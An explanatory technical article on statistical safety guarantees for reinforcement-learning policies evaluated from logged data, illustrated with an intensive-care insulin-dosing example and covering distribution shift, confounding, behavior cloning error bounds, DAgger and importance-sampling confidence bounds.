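# Statistical safety guarantees for a policy learned from logged data

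## What is a statistical guarantee about a policy that has never been run?

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one policy would perform from records that a different policy produced. A statistical guarantee allows for error in that estimate by giving a number that the policy's true performance exceeds, unless the records happen to be unrepresentative. The problem belongs to reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, and it matters most where a trial run is costly or dangerous. *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the examples of treatment plans and automated driving, where every experiment involves real people. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, says that nobody should deploy a policy learned from hospital records without certifying,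 at a stated level of confidence, that it improves on existing care.

### A dosing aid learned from hospital records

Clinicians often give intensive care patients insulin as a continuous drip and adjust the rate when a new blood glucose reading arrives. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, but too much causes dangerously low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to coma or death. *Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) turns the records of 12,209 such patients at one American institution into a dataset for training dosing policies.

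The *state* is the information available to the policy when it makes a decision. Here it is a list of up to 400 recorded events from the previous seven days, such as laboratory results, drugs and vital signs. The *action* is to keep the drip rate, stop the drip, or change the rate by some amount, with one decision at every glucose reading. Each decision receives a *reward*, which in the experiments of Frost and Harris depends on the next reading and drops steeply when glucose is too low or too high. A *trajectory* is one complete sequence of states, actions and outcomes, in this case one patient's episode on the drip. The *horizon*, written H or T, is the number of decisions in a trajectory. The dataset has 13,652 episodes and 376,310 decisions, or about 28 decisions per episode. The *return* is the total reward of a trajectory, which theorists usually rescale to between 0 and 1.

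These records are the *logged data*. The *logging policy*, which many papers call the behavior policy, is whatever rule produced them. Here it is the unwritten habits of many doctors and nurses. The *new policy*, which many papers call the target or evaluation policy, is the dosing rule that an algorithm has learned from the records and that has not yet been used to treat any patient.

### Running a policy decides which states occur

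Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a trajectory τ under a policy π as a product:

p_π(τ) = d₀(s₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) × T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The term d₀ describes the condition in which patients arrive, and T describes how the body responds to a dose. (The literature also uses T for the horizon, which is unrelated.) Neither depends on the policy, so only the middle term changes when a new policy takes over. But that term enters at every step, and each action helps determine the next state, so the new policy also changes the *state distribution*, which is how often each state occurs under a given policy.

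Suppose, for illustration, that when a patient's glucose is in the normal range, the logging policy raises the drip rate in 10% of cases and leaves it alone in the rest. The probability that the next reading is low is 0.20 after a raise and 0.01 otherwise, so low readings follow 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 2.9% of these decisions. A new policy that raises the rate in 90% of the same cases produces low readings 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.01 = 18.1% of the time. With the same patients and the same drug, low readings are now about six times as common. How the new policy responds to them therefore matters much more, but the logs contain few examples of them.

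Statisticians have long studied a milder problem, covariate shift, in which the inputs to a model change but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. The causes usually lie outside the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of an ageing population and contrasts it with a patient triage system that alters which patients arrive and when. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) combine both kinds of change by modelling the data at time t as draws from the mixture (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ. Here D(θ) is the distribution that the deployed model θ produces, Pₜ is the part that drifts for outside reasons, and αₜ is the weight on Pₜ.

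The two kinds of shift call for different remedies. A developer worried about a second hospital with older patients can sample its admissions before installing anything, but the states that a new dosing policy would create do not exist until somebody runs it. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) accordingly separates predictive generalization (accuracy in a new population) from policy generalization (accuracy in the states that patients reach after the policy has changed their treatment), and a model can have the first without the second.

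### The parts of a guarantee

Nearly every guarantee in this field has the same form: *with probability at least 1 − δ, quantity X is at least b, provided assumptions A hold*. X is some fact about the new policy, such as its average return, that nobody can observe without running the policy. The number b is a *lower confidence bound*, which the analyst computes from the logs, and δ is the error rate the analyst accepts beforehand, commonly 0.05. For a harmful quantity, the guarantee is instead that X is at most b, so b is an upper bound. A bound is *vacuous* if it holds for every policy, such as a harm probability of at most 1 or, when returns cannot be negative, an average return of at least 0.

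In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues wrote the safety condition as Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where D is the dataset, a is the learning algorithm, a(D) is the policy it returns and g measures undesirable behaviour, with values above zero counting as a violation. They specify that D is the only source of randomness. If 1,000 hospitals with the same kind of patients and the same treatment habits each collect a log of equal size and apply the same calculation with δ = 0.05, then on average no more than 50 of them will get a false guarantee. Any one hospital's guarantee is either true or false, and the 95% describes the reliability of the method that produced it.

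δ is therefore not a patient's risk. Suppose the hospital shows, with δ = 0.05, that the new policy causes severe hypoglycaemia in at most 1% of episodes. That guarantee allows an expected 137 severe events over the next 13,652 episodes, and it would still be true if they all happened. A larger log might let the hospital make the same claim with δ = 0.001, but that would not make any patient safer. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies policies that learn by live trial, makes the same distinction in its definitions. Its safety constraint limits the expected cost of a run, so single runs may exceed the limit, while its confidence level refers to the randomness of the learning process.

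*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) adds that calling a policy safe expresses a belief about the policy given the observed data, not a property of the policy itself. "Belief" is not quite the right word, because the calculation uses no prior probabilities and instead controls how often the procedure errs.

### Four quantities that a "safety guarantee" may bound

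Much depends on what X is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 99% of episodes under current practice end with a return of 0.80, and 1% end with severe hypoglycaemia and a return of 0.10. The new policy controls glucose better in most patients but harms more patients. Under it, 95% of episodes end with a return of 0.90, and 5% end with severe hypoglycaemia and a return of 0.10.

| Quantity | Current practice | New policy |
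|---|---|---|
| Average return | 0.793 | 0.860 |
| Average return relative to current practice | 0 | +0.067 |
| Probability of severe hypoglycaemia in an episode | 1% | 5% |
| Worst case (lowest return) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A developer could truthfully guarantee that a policy has an average return of at least 0.85 and improves on current practice, even if the policy makes severe hypoglycaemia five times as common.

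Guarantees relative to a baseline are called *safe policy improvement*. They usually state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's average return is no lower than the baseline's minus a permitted shortfall ζ. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) object in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this assumes the baseline is safe and puts no bound on the actual safety of the new policy. The comparison can also use a measure other than return. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues let the user define a separate measure of harm and require that the new policy not increase it. In their tests on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, an ordinary learning algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The constrained algorithm proposed no such policy in 200 trials.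 This is good evidence, though from a simulator, that including a penalty for harm in an average is no substitute for constraining harm separately. The guarantee is still only that the new policy is no more harmful than the baseline.

A guarantee about the probability of a harmful event should be stated separately from one about expected cost. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require that a robot stay within a set of safe states for the whole horizon with at least a given probability, and they point out that a limit on expected cumulative cost is not equivalent. (They also write that probability as 1 − δ, but their δ is the tolerated chance of harm during a run and is unrelated to confidence in the data.) Suppose the limit is an average of 0.1 low readings per episode. A policy could meet it by giving 10% of patients one low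 reading each, or by giving 1% of patients ten each. The limit caps the probability of harm at 10%, because the chance of at least one low reading cannot exceed the expected number of them, but under the second policy the actual probability is only 1%.

A worst-case guarantee is stricter still. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states it as a requirement that a trajectory's total cost stay under its threshold with probability 1. Counting events in a finite log cannot establish this, because a possible event may be missing from the log. The guarantee has to rest on something else, such as a pump that physically cannot exceed a certain rate. Zhao makes a similar recommendation for clinical use, where limits on expected cost may not be enough if a rare violation is severe.

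### Coverage and confounding

*Coverage* is the extent to which the logged data contain the states and actions that the new policy will reach. (Statisticians also use the word for a separate idea, the validity of a confidence interval.) *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) gives a strict version, in which the logging policy must have chosen any action the new policy might choose with probability greater than some positive ε. If this holds in every state, then every state the new policy can reach also has some chance of appearing in the logs. Both policies start from the same patients, and every first action of the new policy has some chance of being logged, so every second state does too, and so on to the end of the trajectory.

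The insulin data have a gap because Frost and Harris removed rate changes of more than 5.5 units per hour from the labelled decisions. Those decisions therefore contain no evidence about a policy that raises the rate by 8 units per hour. More often, there is some evidence but not much. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied clot-preventing drugs in 44,894 stroke patients from a Korean registry. The most common of six treatments went to 58.9% of them and the least common to 1.7%. After reweighting the records to resemble the new policy, Rhee found an *effective sample size* of 0.21%. In a cohort of that size, this corresponds to fewer than a hundred patients treated under the new policy itself.

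*Confounding* means that an unrecorded factor influenced both the logged action and its outcome. Frost and Harris mention visual cues at the bedside. Suppose half of all patients look frail, the record does not say so, and nurses give frail patients a low dose and robust patients a high one. The log shows hypoglycaemia in 20% of low-dose patients and 5% of high-dose patients, so someone who took these rates at face value would give everyone a high dose and expect a rate of 5%. If the dose makes no difference and frailty accounts for the whole gap, that policy would actually give (20% + 5%) / 2 = 12.5%. If a high dose causes hypoglycaemia in 60% of frail patients, it would give 32.5%. Both cases produce the same log, however many records it contains, because no frail patient ever received a high dose. Coverage still looks excellent, because the log shows both doses going to patients who appear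 identical. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, under unobserved confounding, the effect of acting is generally not identifiable from the logs.

Recorded factors can also mislead. Rhee first found an apparent improvement over physicians of 0.0101 on the reward scale (p = 0.0002), and a standard check for hidden confounding found no problem. But the reward was based on disability after three months, which largely reflects how ill the patient was on arrival. When Rhee subtracted the part of the reward predicted by the patient's initial condition, the improvement shrank to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). Both policies start from the same patients, so a quantity fixed before treatment should cancel out of the comparison, and a real advantage should have remained after the subtraction. The test is imperfect because the adjusted reward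 also drops a penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery.

### What the methods assume

Reweighting methods give a logged trajectory more weight when the new policy is more likely than the logging policy to produce it, so they need the probabilities with which the logging policy chose its actions. Software can record these probabilities as it acts, but clinicians leave no such record, so an analyst has to estimate them. Frost and Harris trained a model to imitate clinicians, and its predictions differed from the actual dose change by an average of 0.61 units per hour. Some methods avoid the need for logging probabilities by fitting a model of future reward, but errors in that model can then make their estimates wrong.

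The guarantee also assumes that the log contains every factor that influences both the action and the outcome. Analysts can relax this assumption. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees* (2023) does this with a number Γ that limits how far the assumed action probabilities may be from the true ones, where Γ = 1 means no error. On synthetic data with hidden confounding, the limits computed with Γ = 1 were invalid. A larger Γ makes the claim more credible but less informative, and analysts cannot determine the right value from the log.

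The environment must also stay the same, a condition known as *stationarity*. In the product formula above, d₀ and T must be the same after release as they were in the logs, and so must the rewards. A hospital alters T if it changes its feeding protocol, and d₀ if it starts to admit sicker patients. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh acknowledge that their guarantees are only approximate when the condition fails, and they note that advertisers commonly retrain their policies every day for this reason. A bound for a dosing rule alone also does not apply to the treatment patients receive if clinicians modify, delay or ignore its recommendations, because the policy is then, as Zhao points out, a joint product of human and machine.

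## Why does low error on logged data say little about a new policy?

A developer who has trained a dosing policy on hospital records can easily measure how often it picks the same action as the clinicians. Learning theory turns that measurement into a guarantee about new records of patients whom the clinicians treat. The guarantee doesn't cover what happens when the policy treats patients, which is what the developer wants to know.

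### The standard bound

Suppose an algorithm chooses from a finite set Π of |Π| candidate policies, and count an error whenever a policy's action differs from the logged one. With n independent examples, the following inequality holds for all the candidates at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √( (ln|Π| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The proof has two steps, which *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes* (Sutherland, 2025) sets out for a closely related bound. The first step uses Hoeffding's inequality, a *concentration inequality*, which bounds how far a sample average can lie from the true average, with a stated probability of error. For one policy fixed in advance, the probability that the training error is more than t below the true error is at most exp(−2nt²). The second step is needed because the algorithm uses the same data to choose a policy, and may return one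 that did well by luck. The probability that at least one of the |Π| candidates has a training error more than t too low is at most the sum of these bounds, |Π| exp(−2nt²). Setting this sum equal to δ and solving for t gives the square root.

Only the first step requires test data from the training distribution. Hoeffding's inequality relates a sample's average to the average over the distribution that produced the sample. Clinicians produced the logs, so "true error" here means error on the states that arise when clinicians decide. When the new policy decides, the states come from a different distribution, and the inequality does not apply to the average error there. A bigger log does not help, because it only brings the training error closer to the true error under the clinicians' decisions. A held-out test set removes the |Π| term but does not solve the problem either, because the held-out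 examples must still come from the same distribution as the new ones, as Seldin notes in lecture slides on validation.

The bound can be weak even for error on logged data. Consecutive decisions about one patient are not independent, so n has to count episodes, each scored by its fraction of errors. For the 13,652 insulin episodes, a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is about 0.025. For neural networks, the number of candidates is far larger. Sutherland calculates that a bound of this type would need about 28 billion examples to guarantee, with 50% confidence, that a 100-megabyte network's error is within 20 percentage points of the best candidate's.

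### One mistake in a thousand

The simplest new policy copies the logging policy. Researchers call this *imitation learning*, and they call the logging policy the *expert*, even if it performs poorly. In the most basic form, *behavior cloning*, an algorithm treats the expert's recorded actions as labels and learns to predict them. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the performance lost to its errors can grow with the square of the horizon.

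Suppose the copy errs with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in states that the expert visits. Suppose also that a mistake leads to a state unlike anything in the logs, and that the policy never finds its way back. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it spoils the remaining H − t + 1 steps, counting the mistake itself. Adding up over t gives

expected bad steps = H − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^H) / ε

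which is close to εH²/2 when εH is small. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.52%, and the formula gives 100 − 999 × 0.0952 ≈ 4.9 bad steps. Multiplying the error rate by the number of steps would suggest 0.1. Nine runs in ten are flawless, but a run that goes wrong loses 51 steps on average.

| Horizon H | Bad steps suggested by εH | Expected bad steps with no recovery |
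|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 28 | 0.028 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

All four rows describe policies with the same error on logged data. The results depend mostly on the assumption of no recovery, which is often too pessimistic. A driver who drifts slightly to the left, for example, can usually steer back. But the logs contain too few examples of drifting to determine whether the copy would do the same.

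### The performance difference lemma

The same problem affects policies that are not trying to copy anyone. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact formula for the difference in performance between any two policies. Their version has an infinite horizon with discounted rewards. The finite-horizon form, which Sun (2021) gives in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, is easier to read. Write π for the new policy, π₀ for the logging policy and J for average total reward. Then

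J(π) − J(π₀) = Σₜ E[ Aₜ(s, a) ],  with s drawn from dₜ(π) and a from π

Here the *advantage* Aₜ(s, a) is how much more reward follows if a patient in state s at step t receives action a and then the logging policy's treatment, rather than the logging policy's treatment from step t on. The term dₜ(π) is the distribution of states at step t when the *new* policy has made all the earlier decisions.

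The formula follows from comparing a series of hybrid policies. The first uses π₀ for the whole trajectory, the next uses π for one step and π₀ afterwards, and each later hybrid uses π for one more step, until π makes every decision. Neighbouring hybrids differ in a single action. Both follow π before that action and π₀ after it, so the difference in their expected returns is an average advantage over the states π reaches. These differences add up to the total gap between π and π₀.

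In the earlier example, low glucose readings followed 2.9% of decisions under the logging policy and 18.1% under the new one. Suppose that at the next decision the new policy's action has an advantage of +0.05 when the reading is not low and −0.50 when it is low. The average advantage is 0.971 × 0.05 − 0.029 × 0.50 = +0.034 over the logged states and 0.819 × 0.05 − 0.181 × 0.50 = −0.050 over the states that the new policy produces. An analyst who knew the advantage perfectly in both states, but averaged over the logs, would get the sign of this term wrong. Kakade and Langford call this problem a "measure mismatch".

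The lemma also holds with the two policies exchanged, so that the average is over the logged states. The advantage is then the new policy's, which is still unknown because it depends on how that policy would behave for the rest of the trajectory. But this version gives a quick proof of Ross and Bagnell's bound. If both policies are deterministic and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the advantage is zero where the policies agree and at most H where they differ. They differ εH times on average along the expert's trajectories, so the total loss is at most εH × H = εH².

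### Is the quadratic growth unavoidable?

Ross and Bagnell also gave an example in which a policy with error ε loses on the order of εH². This left open whether a sensible algorithm would ever return such a policy. Behavior cloning would not do so in their example, because it learns the task perfectly from a single expert trajectory.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved a worst-case lower bound on the shortfall in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. For any learning algorithm, there is a task with |S| states on which the average shortfall after N expert trajectories is at least a constant times min{H, |S|H²/N}. In their construction, the expert's action earns a reward and leads to a new state picked at random, while any other action leads to a dead end with no further reward. Many states are so rare that, at any given step, each has about a 37% chance of appearing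 in none of the N trajectories. The expert may follow a different rule at every step, so seeing the right action in a state at step 3 doesn't help the learner choose in the same state at step 40. The learner therefore has to guess whenever it reaches a state that the data don't cover at that step, and a wrong guess leads to the dead end.

Behavior cloning achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic, so no algorithm can improve on it in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Letting the learner act and ask the expert for advice does not help either, since there is nothing left to learn at a dead end. Knowing how actions change the state does help, and Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm that then reduces H² to H^1.5. (All these results concern learning to imitate. Estimating the value of a given policy from logs has hardness results of its own.)

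Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, replied that the worst case is unlike most practice. They study behavior cloning with the *log loss*, which penalises a policy by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each logged action. Language models train on the same loss. Their theorem bounds the shortfall from a deterministic expert, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

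J(expert) − J(copy) ≤ 8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward and n is the number of trajectories. H does not appear.

A special case shows why the bound doesn't depend on the horizon. Suppose all the candidates are deterministic, the expert is one of them, and the algorithm returns a candidate that matches every logged action. Each *trajectory* then counts as one example, and as an error if the candidate departs from the expert anywhere in it. A candidate that errs on a fraction q of trajectories matches the expert on all n logged trajectories with probability (1 − q)^n, which is at most e^(−qn). Lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science use this argument for ordinary classification. Summing over the candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned candidate's q is at most (ln|Π| + ln(1/δ))/n. With the insulin numbers above, that limit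 is 0.12%, whether an episode has 28 decisions or 2,800.

The change of distribution is harmless here because the two policies visit the same states until the first departure, so the fraction q is the same whichever policy is in control. The loss from a departure is at most R, so the shortfall is at most qR. Foster and colleagues extend this reasoning to candidates and experts that choose actions at random.

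This is consistent with the figure of 4.9 bad steps. A policy that errs independently once in a thousand steps still departs from the expert in 9.5% of 100-step runs, and those departures do as much harm as before. The theorem concerns how many demonstrations are needed to rule out such a policy.

Three conditions must hold: the set of candidates contains the expert, the number of candidates does not grow with the horizon, and the total reward stays within a fixed range. In practice, the second condition means that one set of parameters governs every step, as in a language model, where the same network produces every token. When the expert is deterministic and belongs to the set, the number of demonstrations needed for a given shortfall depends on the horizon as follows.

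| | Same parameters at every step | Separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward in a fixed range | No growth with H | Grows with H |
| Reward of up to 1 at every step | Grows with H | Grows with H² |

Rajaraman and colleagues study the setting in the bottom right corner. If the expert chooses at random and every step can earn a reward, the growth is again quadratic, even with shared parameters. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm avoids this in general.

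Their experiments fit the theory. They trained copies of expert policies in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and with rewards rescaled for length, the copies did no worse as the horizon grew. But these copies could represent their experts. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) examined imitation in tasks where the learner sees only part of the state, and found that behavior cloning got markedly worse with the horizon. Its explanation is that having no candidate policy that matches the expert may matter more than having too little data. The insulin records are closer to this case, because no policy that works from the record alone can exactly reproduce decisions that depended on unrecorded bedside cues.

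### Actions on a continuous scale

The argument about whole trajectories also requires the learned policy to match the expert *exactly* most of the time. That is reasonable when the choice is among six drugs, but a drip rate can take any value, and a policy that gives 2.31 units per hour where the expert gave 2.30 does not match. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with a simple curve-fitting problem. From n noiseless samples, a learner can get within about 1/n of the right value, but the expected rate at which it fails to match exactly is still 1. Rounding actions to a grid restores exact matches but introduces rounding errors, which may compound.

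Their main theorem concerns control tasks that look easy. The expert and the system it controls are both smooth and deterministic, and the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially, with or without the expert's control. The learner has n expert trajectories but does not know the system's dynamics. A policy is "simple" if its average action varies smoothly with the current state and its randomness, if any, does not depend on the state. For one family of such tasks, an algorithm can reduce the error on the expert's states to the order of some small εₙ that shrinks as n grows. But any algorithm that returns a simple policy will, on at least one task in the family, have an error in operation over H steps of at least a constant times 1.05^H × εₙ, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^H is about 4 for 28 steps, 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

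The proof uses two systems that no learner can distinguish using the demonstrations. Each has its own expert, whose corrections stabilise that system but would destabilise the other. A learner that copies the corrections closely enough to get a low training error therefore destabilises one of the two systems, and small errors then grow at every step. Sending no control signal would be safe in both systems but would imitate the experts poorly. In a simulation of this construction, it eventually did better than every learned policy. The theorem also covers algorithms that use recorded rewards, so switching from imitation to reinforcement learning on the same logs does not avoid the problem.

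Simchowitz and colleagues show that their construction fails against policies that commit to several actions at a time ("action chunking") or whose randomness varies with the state. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that predicting each action from an earlier state reduces compounding error as much as chunking does. Expert data that are sufficiently spread out also help, because they include examples of correction. But if the system is unstable when left alone, no method that relies only on expert trajectories can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

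These are worst cases, and nothing here shows that blood glucose behaves like the constructed systems. But milder versions of the problem affect ordinary robots. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) analyses robots whose motors pull the arm towards the position the policy outputs. Its bound on the chance of failure multiplies the error on held-out data by a factor that depends on the motors' stiffness and damping, so ranking controllers by held-out error alone can put them in the wrong order. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends supplementing held-out error with full-task runs.

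### DAgger collects data from the learner's own states

When the expert's data lack states that the learner reaches, one remedy is to collect data from those states. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed an algorithm for this, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). DAgger first trains a policy by behavior cloning. It then runs the policy and records the states reached, and the expert labels each state with the action they would have taken there. The algorithm adds these examples to the dataset, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the cycle.

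This lets the developer measure ε, the policy's error rate on its *own* states. The performance difference lemma then gives a loss of at most uHε, where u is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With ε = 0.001, H = 100 and u = 2, the bound is 0.2 steps. Ross and colleagues prove that, for suitable loss functions, at least one of the policies DAgger produces comes close to this bound after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH. However, ε stays high if no candidate policy can match the expert on all the states collected. And if mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as H, which makes the bound εH² again.

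One test of DAgger used a kart-racing game, with a human demonstrating how to steer. Behavior cloning did not improve with more laps of demonstration, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not include recoveries. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the data had no examples of what to do right next to one. Compounding errors are a serious problem only to the extent that actions affect later inputs. In handwriting recognition, where the only such effect was that the previously predicted letter became an input to the next prediction, DAgger made a much smaller difference, raising accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

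DAgger has to run the learner to sample from its state distribution, because calculating that distribution would require knowing how the environment responds. This is harmless in a game, but in a hospital it would mean treating patients with the earliest policies, which are likely to be the worst. Ross and colleagues let the expert make some of the decisions in early rounds, which reduces exposure to those policies but doesn't eliminate it. A silent trial, in which nobody follows the policy's recommendations, would be safe. But clinicians would still determine which states occur, so the trial would only measure ε on the clinicians' states again.

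### What a bound on the logged distribution certifies

Such a bound certifies how well a policy predicts the logging policy's actions in cases the logging policy handles. This is the right guarantee for a tool that only forecasts what clinicians will do.

For a very close copy, low error also limits the harm from running the policy. The expected number of departures in a trajectory is εH, so the chance of at least one is no more than εH. The two policies produce the same states until the first departure, so the probability of any event can rise by at most εH. (If the logging policy chooses at random, ε becomes the average total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions.) With ε = 0.001 and 28 decisions per episode, a 1% rate of severe hypoglycaemia could rise to at most 3.8%, however badly the policy behaves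 after it departs. But with the margin of 0.025 calculated at the start of this section in place of ε, the bound would allow a rise of 70 percentage points.

A policy meant to improve on the clinicians' decisions must deliberately depart from some of them. If it changes one decision in ten, εH is 2.8 and the resulting bound on the probability of harm is vacuous.

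## How can logged data give a lower bound on a new policy's performance?

If a new policy changes one decision in ten, its similarity to the clinicians gives no useful guarantee. But the logs also record what happened after each decision. Clinicians sometimes choose different treatments in the same state, so some patients received the treatment that the new policy would have chosen. *Importance sampling* estimates the new policy's performance by averaging the recorded outcomes, with more weight on those patients and less on the others.

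### Why reweighting works

The *importance weight* of a logged trajectory is its probability under the new policy π divided by its probability under the logging policy π₀. Written out with the product formula for trajectories, it is

w(τ) = [ d₀(s₀) ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ] / [ d₀(s₀) ∏ₜ π₀(aₜ | sₜ) T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ] = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ)

The unknown terms, d₀ for how patients arrive and T for how their bodies respond, appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. The analyst therefore needs only the two policies' action probabilities, not a model of the patient.

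Multiplying each return R(τ) by its weight gives a *weighted return*. Its average over everything the logging policy might produce is

Σ p_π₀(τ) × [p_π(τ) / p_π₀(τ)] × R(τ) = Σ p_π(τ) R(τ) = J(π)

where J(π) is the new policy's true average return. The estimate is therefore unbiased: across many logs of the same size, its errors average out to zero. The cancellation of p_π₀(τ) requires coverage, because a trajectory that the logging policy never produces cannot contribute to the sum.

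In the earlier glucose example, the logging policy raises the drip rate in 10% of cases and the new policy in 90%. A logged raise gets weight 0.90/0.10 = 9, and a logged unchanged rate gets 0.10/0.90 = 1/9. Raises followed by a low reading make up 2% of the logged decisions, and unchanged rates followed by a low reading make up 0.9%. The weighted total is 9 × 2% + 0.9%/9 = 18.1%, which equals the rate of low readings under the new policy.

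### Truncating the largest weighted returns

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one log. Weights multiply from step to step, so two raises in a row have weight 81, and a few trajectories can dominate the average. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives an example from a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Across 100,000 logged trajectories of 20 steps each, the weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible weighted return was about 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion.

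That last number ruins the standard inequalities. For n independent values between 0 and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound by subtracting b√(ln(1/δ)/2n) from the sample mean. An *empirical Bernstein inequality* uses the sample variance S² as well. In the version by Maurer and Pontil, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true mean ≥ sample mean − √(2S² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

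This divides b by about n instead of √n, but a b in the billions is still far too large for 100,000 trajectories.

Thomas and colleagues solve the problem by choosing a threshold c and replacing every weighted return X by Y = min(X, c). Since Y is never larger than X, the mean of Y cannot be larger than the mean of X. Any number that lies below the mean of Y must therefore also lie below the new policy's true performance. The truncated values all lie between 0 and c, so the Bernstein inequality applies to them with c in place of b:

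J(π) ≥ mean of Y − √(2S² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where S² is now the sample variance of Y.

A low threshold c keeps the last term small but removes much of the mean. In the mountain-car data, the best c was around 100, which makes the last term about 0.009. The analyst has to choose c without looking at the data used to compute the bound, because trying many thresholds on those data and keeping the highest bound would push the error rate above δ. Thomas and colleagues therefore use one twentieth of the trajectories to predict which c will give the highest bound, and compute the bound on the rest. They call this scheme ad hoc, but the bound remains valid even if a poor choice of c weakens it.

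| Inequality | What the penalty depends on | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Largest possible weighted return, divided by √n | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Largest possible weighted return, divided by n | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Largest weighted return in the sample | 0.055 |
| Truncated empirical Bernstein | Chosen threshold c | 0.154 |

The first two bounds are vacuous, since no return is below 0. Both figures correspond to a largest possible value of about 1.5 billion, which is somewhat less than 10^9.4, but using 10^9.4 would not change this conclusion. Anderson's inequality uses the sample's whole distribution and does not need b. However, it requires all trajectories to come from a single logging policy, while the truncated bound can combine logs from several.

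The method still needs a lot of data when rewards are rare. In a second test, Thomas and colleagues trained a simulator on visits to a large company's website and evaluated a new policy for choosing advertisements. The logging policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086, an improvement of 12%. With 2 million logged trajectories, the 95% lower bound was 0.077, just high enough to certify that the new policy was better. With 5 million, the bound rose to 0.0803, which certifies an improvement of 5%.

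### Tighter bounds from approximations

Analysts with less data often use methods whose error rate is only approximately δ. A one-sided *t-test* treats the sample mean as normally distributed and subtracts a multiple of its standard error. The *bootstrap* draws a new sample of n weighted returns from the existing ones, with replacement, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The spread of the resulting means estimates the uncertainty. The BCa variant also corrects for skew.

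*High Confidence Policy Improvement* tested how often such bounds are wrong. Thomas and colleagues drew between 20 and 2,000 values from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail, computed a 95% lower bound on its mean, and repeated this 100,000 times. The truncated bound was never wrong, so it was far more cautious than it had to be. The t-test's error rate was below the permitted 5% for small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew. BCa's error rate stayed near 5% at all sample sizes. BCa can also need much less data than the truncated bound. On mountain car, the truncated bound could certify an improved policy from 900 trajectories, whereas BCa sometimes needed only 50.

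The gamma distribution is an easy test, though, because the largest of 2,000 draws from it is typically about five times the mean. The largest weighted return in the mountain-car data was more than 1,600 times the mean. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, describe a bootstrap bound as having approximately the permitted error rate, with no guarantee that it won't exceed that rate. They add that medical researchers routinely use the bootstrap for high-risk predictions.

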